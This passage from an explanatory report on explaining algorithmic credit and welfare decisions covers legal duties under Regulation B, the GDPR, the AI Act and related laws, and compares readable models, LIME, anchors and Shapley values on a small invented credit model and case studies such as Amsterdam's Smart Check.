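The separate terms rank the missed payment first, high debt second and job tenure third when the applicant is compared with all applicants. Job tenure drops out when the comparison is with the wider group of accepted applicants, because everyone in that group also has short tenure. The missed payment drops out too when the comparison is with the narrower group, which leaves high debt as the only reason. The model and the applicant are the same in each column. The comparison group changes attributions in much the same way, as the section on Shapley values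 explains.

The two factors together produce the largest number in the first two columns. The commentary assumes a traditional scorecard, where each factor has its own points, and gives no rule for dividing points that two factors produce together. In the comparison with all applicants, whichever factor receives the 12.75 shared points, the missed payment or the high debt, ranks first. Boosted trees do not give each factor its own points, so a lender using them needs an attribution method to rank the reasons. It is difficult to show that this ranking is "substantially similar" to one that the commentary defines only for scorecards. The lender should record its choice of comparison group and attribution method before the first refusal, so that it cannot later pick whichever gives the most convenient reasons.

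### Colorado, the United Kingdom and bank supervisors

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further than Regulation B and covered more than credit. As passed, it required a deployer that made an adverse consequential decision with a high-risk system to state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data it processed. The deployer also had to give the person a chance to correct the data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 and left debate over rewriting it to the next session. Firms should check the current text before designing a notice based on the 2024 version.

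The United Kingdom moved away from the EU's approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new rules, in force since February 2026. Firms may now make significant automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply to a lender whose loan officer merely approves every score. UK courts may consider Dun & Bradstreet Austria but do not have to follow it.

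The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the standard guidance on model risk in American banks, SR 11-7, in 2011. They called on banks to examine whether a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes, including for models they buy. The OCC began to relax its expectations for community banks in October 2025, so banks should check for later revisions. Supervisory guidance is not binding law and gives applicants no right to an explanation, but a bank that has examined its model properly is less likely to send them a wrong reason.

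None of these laws prescribes a method of explanation. The commentary on Regulation B expressly leaves the choice open, and the CJEU described what the person must be able to understand without specifying how the firm should compute the explanation. But the duties require explanations to answer different questions, so a method that suits one duty may be of little use for another.

| Legal duty | Question it asks | Kind of explanation that could answer it |
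|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How did the firm use my data to reach this result? | A plain account of the data used and their effect, with statements of which changes would have altered the result |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | On what grounds can I contest the decision? | The same account, together with the data on file and a review by a person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | The main reasons for the output, and a description of what the reviewer did with it |
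| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | What were the principal reasons for the refusal? | Usually no more than four reason codes, ranked against a recorded comparison group |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Why was the decision adverse, and what did the system contribute? | Principal reasons, with the system's role and the types and sources of data |
| UK rules on automated decisions | What did the firm decide about me, and how can I challenge it? | Notice of the decision, an account of the logic, and access to a person who can change the outcome |
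| SR 11-7 | Is the model sound enough for this use? | Validation and global explanations, with individual explanations to help find faults |

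## Using a model that people can read

A lender that uses an interpretable model can explain each decision from the model's own calculation. The usual choices for decisions about people are points-based scorecards, small decision trees and additive models.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard or a tree

A points scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up, so the list of points explains the score. The small credit model is nearly a scorecard. It starts at 5 and adds 10 points for a missed payment (M), 8 for high debt (D) and 4 for short job tenure (L). But it also adds 15 points when a missed payment and high debt occur together, which a plain scorecard can't represent. The closest scorecard, fitted by least squares to the whole population, is about 4.3 + 19.3M + 11.5D + 4L. It gives applicants with only a missed payment and short job tenure a risk of 27.6% instead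 of 19%. The lender would now refuse these applicants, who make up 2% of all applicants.

Most credit scorecards add points on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). The interaction is much weaker on that scale, and the closest scorecard of this kind gives the same people a risk of about 23% and accepts them. The drawback is that a point no longer changes the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a 5% risk to 9.5% and a 40% risk to 57%.

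A decision tree explains a decision by the path the case takes through it. A tree with two tests reproduces every decision of the invented lender. It checks whether an applicant has missed a payment and, if so, whether she has high debt. The lender refuses only people with both. The applicant was refused because she has both, and her job tenure did not affect the decision. The tree is less exact about her risk, because it gives everyone at the end of that path the group's average of 39.6%, while hers is 42%.

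A tree that checks debt first makes the same decisions. But its explanation for accepting an applicant with neither problem is her low debt, while the first tree's explanation is her clean payment record. Larger models can also be equally accurate but give different reasons, as the section on testing explanations discusses.

Standard software builds a tree greedily, choosing the best test at each step without looking ahead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) also tested a method that searches for the provably best small tree on yes-or-no inputs. Such trees are smaller, but models built to be sparse took much longer to train.

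### Additive models with pairwise terms

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points of a scorecard with a curve for each input. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, give the general formula, which with pairwise terms is:

g(E[y | x]) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a person with inputs x, and β is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve, called a shape function, that gives the contribution of one input at each of its values. Each fⱼₖ does the same for a selected pair of inputs. The function g sets the scale, which is usually log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. In the small credit model, g changes nothing, β is 5, the single terms are 10, 8 and 4 when the facts are present, and the joint term is 15.

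The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research. It uses boosted trees but trains each tree on a single input, taking the inputs in turn. All the trees for one input add up to one curve that a person can plot. The software then looks for pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining error and adds terms for the most useful ones. To explain one case, the reviewer looks up the value of each term at the applicant's inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that this local explanation is exact because the prediction is the sum of those values.

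Credit researchers have also combined trees with scorecards. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes penalized logistic tree regression, which feeds inputs from shallow trees into a logistic regression that penalizes large weights. In the small credit model, one such input could be "missed payment and high debt", with its own row.

However, different sets of terms can give the same predictions. Suppose the lender fits the single terms first and then fits the joint term to what is left, which is roughly how the explainable boosting machine works. The single terms are then those of the least-squares scorecard above, and the joint term shrinks to 2.9 for this applicant.

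| Term | Formula as written | Single terms fitted first | Joint term split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 5 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Missed payment | 10 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| High debt | 8 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Short job tenure | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Missed payment and high debt together | 15 | 2.9 | – |
| Predicted risk (%) | 42 | 42 | 42 |

All three columns describe the same model exactly, so someone has to decide how to report the joint term. Splitting it gives the applicant a short list, but hides that neither problem would have led to a refusal without the other. The lender would do better to tell her that the main reason was a missed payment combined with high debt. If it has to send separate reason codes, it can list both, starting with the missed payment, which comes first in every column.

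### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for using only readable models in high-stakes decisions. It treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the original. If the second model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, for example, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person receiving an explanation generally cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases.

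The second model can also predict the first model's outputs well while relying on an input that the first never uses. ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Her other main claim is that people usually gain nothing by using an opaque model. She argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding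 mistakes in the data and trying again. She accepts that an opaque model might be necessary somewhere, but had not yet seen such a case. She thinks firms prefer opaque models partly because they can charge for them.

Rudin's first argument is strong against methods that build an imitation of the model, but weaker against some others. For example, anyone who can run the lender's model can verify that the applicant's risk would be 17% without the missed payment. That statement is incomplete, as the previous section explained, but it is exactly true even if the model has a million trees, because it describes only this applicant. The argument therefore does not show that every post hoc explanation must be false. Rudin's case for banning opaque models in high-stakes decisions depends heavily on the claim that a readable model would be just as accurate.

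### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Older readable models can perform much worse than models that are hard to read. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each outcome class equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358, against 0.974 for XGBoost. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that second data set, so a lender that tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance it had to give up for a readable model.

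Explainable boosting machines come much closer. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could identify which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had already had a heart attack. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not.

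| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8440 |

The explainable boosting machine was within 0.001 of the best model. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Every model scored about 0.05 higher when the inputs included two consequences of heart disease, such as an earlier diagnosis of angina, which is the same kind of leakage as in the police example.

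TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a class of rivals that did not exist when Rudin wrote. Such a model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It receives the lender's past cases as context and predicts new ones without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports one of the larger leads for this class, with TabPFN averaging 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828 over 49 classification data sets. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) lists a later version, TabPFN-3, behind XGBoost on the hospital data set MIMIC, at 0.792 to 0.819.

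It is harder to estimate from leaderboards how much accuracy a readable model gives up. TabArena rates models by how often they beat one another, with a default random forest (an average of many trees) set at 1,000. *TabArena* (2025) reports ratings of 1,532 for a tuned combination of boosted trees and 1,414 for a tuned TabPFN v2. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,626 for TabPFN-3 and 1,676 for its own foundation model, which placed 11th of 99 entries. A rating of 1,676 implies winning about 98% of comparisons with the default forest. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, so a hospital cannot use a rating to work out how many more patients the model would identify.

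Jia and colleagues ranked readable and opaque models together on regression data sets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. TabPFN had the best average rank for absolute error (1.63), followed by the explainable boosting machine (2.26) and XGBoost (3.30). Linear regression (4.33) and a single decision tree (4.78) did worse. The result is encouraging for additive models, although TabPFN had helped to choose their interaction terms. Billa and colleagues tested readable methods more broadly, on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as whether a borrower will default.

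These results support Rudin's view for many tabular problems, provided the readable model is a modern one. They do not support a general rule, and Carrillo and colleagues found an opaque model more accurate than the readable alternative in their work on poverty in Costa Rica. An institution should fit an explainable boosting machine and a strong opaque model to its own data, then count how many decisions would differ and how many of those would be better. Where nobody knows how to build a readable model that works, as with large language models, post hoc methods are often the only option. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, acknowledge this in *Position*.

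### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city began designing it in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

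It chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It also gave journalists several versions of the model, which let them build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored her.

The city then measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The choice of measure matters because, among the people the model flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (40%) than about non-Dutch ones (33%). The city reweighted the training cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality, which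 nearly removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on its chosen measure.

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

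Readability made the system easier to inspect but did not reveal the bias. None of the 15 inputs was nationality or gender, so neither appeared among the model's terms. The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. Nor could the terms show whether caseworkers had labelled the past cases fairly. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for why the bias reversed, and chance may have contributed in a pilot of this size.

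Readable terms can help fix a problem once someone has measured it. In the heart-attack study, the explainable boosting machine detected 75.4% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89.0% of the men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to about 4 percentage points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced it to about 1 point by also adjusting the starting value for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for women and men worked about as well, and this can be done just as easily with boosted trees.

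Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients and advocates objected more fundamentally that the system was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and asked the city to stop before the pilot began. Making the model readable could not settle that disagreement. Ending the pilot didn't remove the bias either, since the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treated most groups more equally than staff did.

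### When a readable model stops being readable

Rudin suggests that people can keep roughly seven things in mind at once. A model can quickly exceed that without changing its form if it includes interaction terms. Fifteen inputs allow 105 pairwise terms, and two hundred allow 19,900. Jia and colleagues note that interaction terms often make a model harder to interpret, which is a reason to keep only a few. Trees have the same problem, though less obviously. A person can follow the ten tests that led to her own decision, but a full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves, and her path doesn't show whether the tree treats similar people alike.

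A model with few terms can still have inputs that nobody understands. The composite of arrest data that Amarasinghe and colleagues mention is a principal component, a weighted sum of many columns, with weights chosen to capture as much of the columns' variation as possible. The additive model may show exactly how much this composite contributed to a score, but a police officer cannot tell what she did to produce the composite's value. Familiar inputs can also be hard to interpret when they overlap. Public agencies often count the same events over several periods, such as jail bookings in the last six months, twelve months and five years. Shifting points among these counts can leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, so the points for any one count mean little on their own.

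Even a scorecard with four rows isn't readable if one of them is a score from a credit bureau. The applicant can see how many points she lost because of the bureau's score, but she has to ask the bureau why that score was low, as OQ did with SCHUFA.

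## Altering the inputs and fitting a simple local model

A lender that cannot see how its model works can still alter a copy of the applicant's file and check what the model predicts. Some methods need a handful of these altered copies, and others need thousands.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one fact and keeps the rest the same. The applicant's risk is 42. Removing the missed payment lowers it by 25 points, removing the high debt lowers it by 23, and longer job tenure lowers it by 4. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining individual predictions this way in 2008, according to Carrillo and colleagues.

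The drops are accurate, but they are not shares of her risk. They add up to 52 points, while her risk is only 37 points higher than that of an applicant with none of the three problems. The difference is 15 points that arise only when the missed payment and the high debt are both present. Removing either one removes all 15, so the total counts them twice.

The opposite error occurs when either of two facts would be enough on its own. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has high debt. An applicant with both problems is still refused if either one is removed, so the method gives each zero importance. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested a procedure that removes inputs one by one. It did badly on decision trees because removing a single input often left the prediction unchanged.

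### Curves for one person

Changing an input such as income once tests only one of its many possible values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. The analyst varies one input across its range, keeps the rest of a person's record fixed, and plots the predictions. Repeating this for many people gives one curve per person. Averaging the curves gives the partial dependence plot, an older tool.

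The average can hide differences between individuals. In the small credit model, high debt adds 23 points for the 20% of applicants who have missed a payment and 8 for everyone else, so the average rise of 11 applies to none of them. The individual curves are parallel when inputs do not interact, so different slopes reveal an interaction.

Goldstein and colleagues modelled the symptom scores of 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average line was flat, as if the two treatments worked equally well, but the individual curves showed predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction, a range of almost 20% of the observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

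An ICE curve varies only one input at a time. A model with 15 inputs therefore needs 15 plots for each person, and none of them shows what happens when two inputs change together.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in the same 2016 paper. It changes several inputs at once and summarizes the results with a simple model, called a surrogate, which only has to imitate the original near one case. To explain the refusal, the software takes these steps:

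1. It generates synthetic inputs by randomly altering the applicant's record, often 5,000 of them.
2. It runs the lender's model on each one and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each synthetic input a weight, which is larger the more closely the input resembles the applicant.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted predictions, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

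Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g, within a class G of simple models, that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model and x is the applicant. The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near her:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a synthetic input, and z′ is a simplified version that records only which of the applicant's facts z keeps. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the synthetic input and the applicant. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

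The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complicated surrogates. In practice the analyst sets a maximum number of inputs, K. The software picks K inputs with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the surrogate on those inputs by weighted least squares. If the lender sets K at 2, the applicant's explanation omits job tenure.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

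The small credit model has only eight possible combinations of facts, so the surrogate can be fitted to all of them without random sampling. The only remaining choice is how much weight to give the combinations that differ from the applicant's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width as ¾√n for n inputs, which is 1.30 here. The middle row of the table uses that width in the formula above, with the squared distance equal to the number of changed facts.

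| Kernel | Missed payment | High debt | Short job tenure | Surrogate's risk for the applicant (true value 42) | Surrogate's risk for someone with no problems (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17.5 | 15.5 | 4 | 38.25 | 1.25 |
| Width 1.30 | 19.7 | 17.7 | 4 | 40.1 | −1.2 |
| Very narrow | 25 | 23 | 4 | 42 | −10 |

LIME's coefficient for the missed payment is 10 + 15p, where p is the weighted share of synthetic inputs that still have high debt. With equal weights, p is one half, so LIME splits the 15 joint points evenly between the missed payment and the debt. As the kernel narrows, p rises to 1, and LIME reproduces the one-at-a-time drops. The coefficient for job tenure is always 4 because tenure does not interact with the other inputs.

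These answers are all valid. The narrow kernel describes what happens if one fact changes, while the wide one averages over many combinations of changes. But an applicant who is told that her missed payment "contributed 25 points" cannot know that another setting would have given 17.5. The order of the reasons is the same in all three rows, so a lender that only ranks reason codes is safer here than one that quotes the numbers.

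By default, LIME divides each numerical input into bins, usually quartiles, and fits the surrogate only on whether each synthetic value falls in the same bin as the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed this procedure mathematically for a linear model. They found that the average coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, but that poorly chosen settings can make an important input vanish from the explanation. If the kernel is too narrow, every synthetic case with non-negligible weight lies in the applicant's own bins, so the surrogate has no cases from other bins for comparison.

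The number of bins can matter even more than the kernel. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains one prediction of a linear model with ten inputs. Moving from four bins to five put every coefficient near zero, while the kernel width had no effect on their size in that setting. For example, if risk falls in a straight line as income rises, and synthetic incomes are spread evenly over five equal bins, the average risk inside the middle bin equals the average outside it. For an applicant in that bin, income gets a coefficient of zero however strongly it affects the prediction.

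### How much LIME varies from run to run

Because LIME generates its synthetic inputs at random, two runs on the same person can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". In their tests on readable models that used at most ten inputs per prediction, LIME recovered more than 90% of the inputs that mattered. But *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists five later studies, from 2018 to 2021, that raised instability or related problems.

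Recent measurements suggest that the top of LIME's ranking of inputs is fairly dependable and that the rest is less so. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. He used LIME to explain 120 predictions five times each, with 5,000 synthetic inputs per run. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.997 for KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values. LIME's attribution for age varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's, but the variation was typically less than half a percent of the total attribution. The three most important inputs were usually the same in both runs.

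The surrogate's poor fit is a bigger concern in this experiment than the noise. The median surrogate accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's predictions around the person, and a fifth of the surrogates accounted for less than half. Patel had turned off LIME's default binning. Turning it back on raised the median to about 62%.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how far down a ranked list of inputs a reader can trust the order. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets, and counted how many of the top inputs kept clearly separate attributions across the runs. With a random forest on data about customers leaving a company, SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, had a longer trustworthy list than LIME in every case. On heart-disease data, SHAP's list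 was at least as long as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's in 36%.

The stability of LIME explanations also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores this stability on a German credit data set, with higher scores meaning more stable explanations. Explanations of a random forest scored 0.791, while those of models built with three boosted-tree programs scored between 0.636 and 0.713. A lender that switches from a random forest to boosted trees for accuracy may therefore get less stable explanations.

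Generating more synthetic inputs reduces the random error. Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear models implies that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many inputs roughly halve it. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs match, but it hides the variation without reducing it. Neither remedy helps with the kernel width, since the rows of the table above differ even though it involved no random sampling.

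Other researchers have replaced the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes a non-linear one, HF-LIME, and reports lower median error and less variation between cases than LIME on diabetes and wine data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped neural network. A more flexible surrogate can capture interactions that a linear one misses, but the applicant no longer gets a short list of coefficients, and the surrogate itself may need explaining. Verma and Dickerson also pointed out that firms had no agreed way to measure whether LIME or one of its variants would be more useful to them.

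Computing time limits what firms can do about the noise. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees. At that rate, explaining 100,000 refusals would take one laptop about three and a half days, and running each explanation five times to check its stability would take more than two weeks.

### Anchors: rules that fix the decision

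A LIME explanation does not show which other people it applies to. An applicant who learns that high debt added 17.7 points cannot tell whether the same would be true of her brother. LIME's inventors tried to solve this problem in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which replaces the coefficients with an if-then rule. When a person meets the rule's conditions, the model nearly always makes the same decision, whatever the person's other characteristics.

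Two numbers describe a rule. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision as the person being explained. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a threshold, usually 95%, and the software looks for the anchor with the greatest coverage. These are the candidates for the refused applicant, calculated over the whole population of the small credit model:

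| Rule | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 15 | 100 |
| Short job tenure | 15 | 40 |
| High debt | 50 | 30 |
| Missed payment | 75 | 20 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 100 | 15 |
| All three | 100 | 6 |

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. The software cannot calculate precision exactly for a real model, so it estimates precision from synthetic inputs. It draws more inputs when two candidates have similar estimates, and accepts a rule only when there is strong evidence that its precision is high enough. Here it would choose "missed payment and high debt". The previous section recommended giving the applicant this explanation, and the software can find it without access to the formula.

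The rule explains the decision but not the score, so it is the same for an applicant who scores 38 as for one who scores 42. It also does not show which fact mattered more. An anchor does not generally show how to get accepted, either. In this model, everyone the rule does not cover is accepted, but a larger model could have refused the same person for several reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues also computed anchors for a model of 400 boosted trees trained on loans from the Lending Club website. A credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. In data on released prisoners, one anchor for predicted rearrest included being male and black. This showed the model's use of race and gender more plainly than a list of weights might have.

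On the lending data with boosted trees, simulated users who applied anchors to new cases predicted correctly 99.3% of the time, against 79.9% for those who applied LIME's coefficients to every case. In a small study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for the income model answered 43% of the questions and got all of those right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME.

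Requiring high precision can make coverage very low. The anchors for a neural network trained on the prisoner data covered only 1.1% of cases on average. Near the model's cut-off, where almost any change flips the decision, a rule may have to include most of the person's details. One anchor for a man just above the income model's cut-off had nine conditions, including his country, race and occupation. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method needs numerical inputs to be divided into bins, may find no suitable rule if the threshold is too strict, and takes a lot of computation.

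### Synthetic inputs that describe nobody

All of these methods can test the model on made-up people who could not exist. The counts of jail bookings in the previous section overlap, so software that changes only the six-month count may create someone with three bookings in the last six months and none in the last twelve. Patel notes that when a model stores occupation as a row of yes-or-no columns, LIME may alter each column separately and produce people with two occupations or none.

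Training fits a model to real records, so it does little to control what the model predicts for combinations that never occur. Suppose, contrary to the table of applicants, that nobody had ever missed a payment without also having high debt. The lender could then have ended up with this formula instead:

risk = 5 + 8D + 4L + 25MD

The new model gives every real applicant the same risk as the original, so testing on past loans could not distinguish them, but their explanations differ. In the original model, removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's risk by 25 and removing the high debt lowers it by 23. In the new model, the drops are 25 and 33, so high debt becomes the main reason. LIME with equal weights also reverses the order, with the missed payment going from 17.5 to 12.5 and high debt from 15.5 to 20.5. Both explanations are faithful to their models, and they differ only because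 the models make different predictions for applicants who do not exist.

Goldstein and colleagues showed the same thing with a random forest. They simulated 1,000 cases with two inputs that were never both positive. The forest's curves still rose in the region with no data, apparently copying a pattern from elsewhere in the data. They recommend marking each person's real value on that person's ICE curve, so that the reader can see how much of the curve is extrapolation. A dishonest firm could also exploit this problem. Patel cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues showing that a biased model can give outputs that appear unbiased on synthetic inputs, so that LIME and SHAP produce a harmless explanation.

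More realistic sampling helps, but the choice of sample then affects the answer. Only 5% of the invented lender's applicants have missed a payment without having high debt, but they make up a quarter of the eight equally weighted combinations. If LIME weighted the combinations by how common they are among applicants, it would give the missed payment 19.3 points and high debt 11.5, the same as in the least-squares scorecard in the previous section. Most people who have missed a payment also have high debt, so the missed payment gets most of the credit for what the two do together.

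Another approach is to compare only real people. Applicants with high debt have an average risk of 27.1% and the others 7.3%, a difference of 19.8 points. Much of that difference arises because people with high debt are more likely to have missed a payment. Carrillo and colleagues describe this weakness in marginal plots and recommend accumulated local effects instead. This method takes people whose value for a feature lies in a short interval, changes that value from one end of the interval to the other, and adds up the average changes in prediction across intervals. The synthetic inputs stay close to real ones, but the result is still an average, so it can hide the difference between the applicant's 23 points and everyone else's 8.

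## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

The missed payment and the high debt together produce 15 points, and LIME divides those points in a way that depends on the kernel width. Shapley values divide them by a fixed rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. For a prediction, the rule divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and a reference among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP.

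### From a value function to an attribution

The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when the analyst keeps the applicant's facts that are in the set S and replaces the rest. The simplest method is to take the replacements from one reference person, such as an applicant with none of the three problems. Keeping nothing then gives 5, keeping only the missed payment gives 15, keeping the missed payment and the high debt gives 38, and keeping everything gives 42.

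Suppose the analyst adds the applicant's facts to the reference one at a time. The missed payment adds 10 points if it comes before the high debt and 25 if it comes after, so its contribution depends on the order. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Three facts have six orders, and the missed payment comes before the high debt in half of them, so its Shapley value is (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5. High debt adds 8 if it comes before the missed payment and 23 if it comes after, for an average of 15.5. Short job tenure always adds 4. The three values sum to 37, the difference between the applicant's prediction of 42 and the reference prediction of 5.

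For a set F of d inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

Mathematicians justify this rule by showing that it is the only one that meets four conditions. The attributions add up to the whole difference from the reference (efficiency). Two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution (symmetry). An input that never adds anything gets zero (the dummy condition). If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two models (additivity).

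Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, which includes consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's attribution cannot fall. They showed that any other way of splitting a prediction into a sum over the inputs breaks either consistency or efficiency (which they call local accuracy). LIME breaks efficiency in the previous section's example, where its surrogate at the default kernel width gives the applicant a risk of 40.1 instead of 42.

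These proofs take the value function as given. They do not show which value function is right, and most of the disagreement about Shapley values is about which one to choose.

### Choosing the reference

The values change if we compare the applicant with somebody the lender accepted, whose only problem is a missed payment and whose risk is 15. Both people missed a payment, so that input gets 0. High debt gets 23 and short job tenure gets 4, which sum to 27. The main reason for the refusal is now the debt instead of the missed payment, although the model and the applicant are the same.

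The reference can also be a group. The analyst then compares the applicant with each member and averages the results. This makes it possible to repeat the comparisons that American law permits for reason codes, this time with the joint points divided:

| Reference | Reference's risk | Missed payment | High debt | Short job tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 4 | 37 |
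| Missed payment only | 15 | 0 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Accepted at 19 | 19 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Accepted at 17 or 19 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 5.75 | 0 | 24.5 |
| All applicants | 13.25 | 15.125 | 11.225 | 2.4 | 28.75 |

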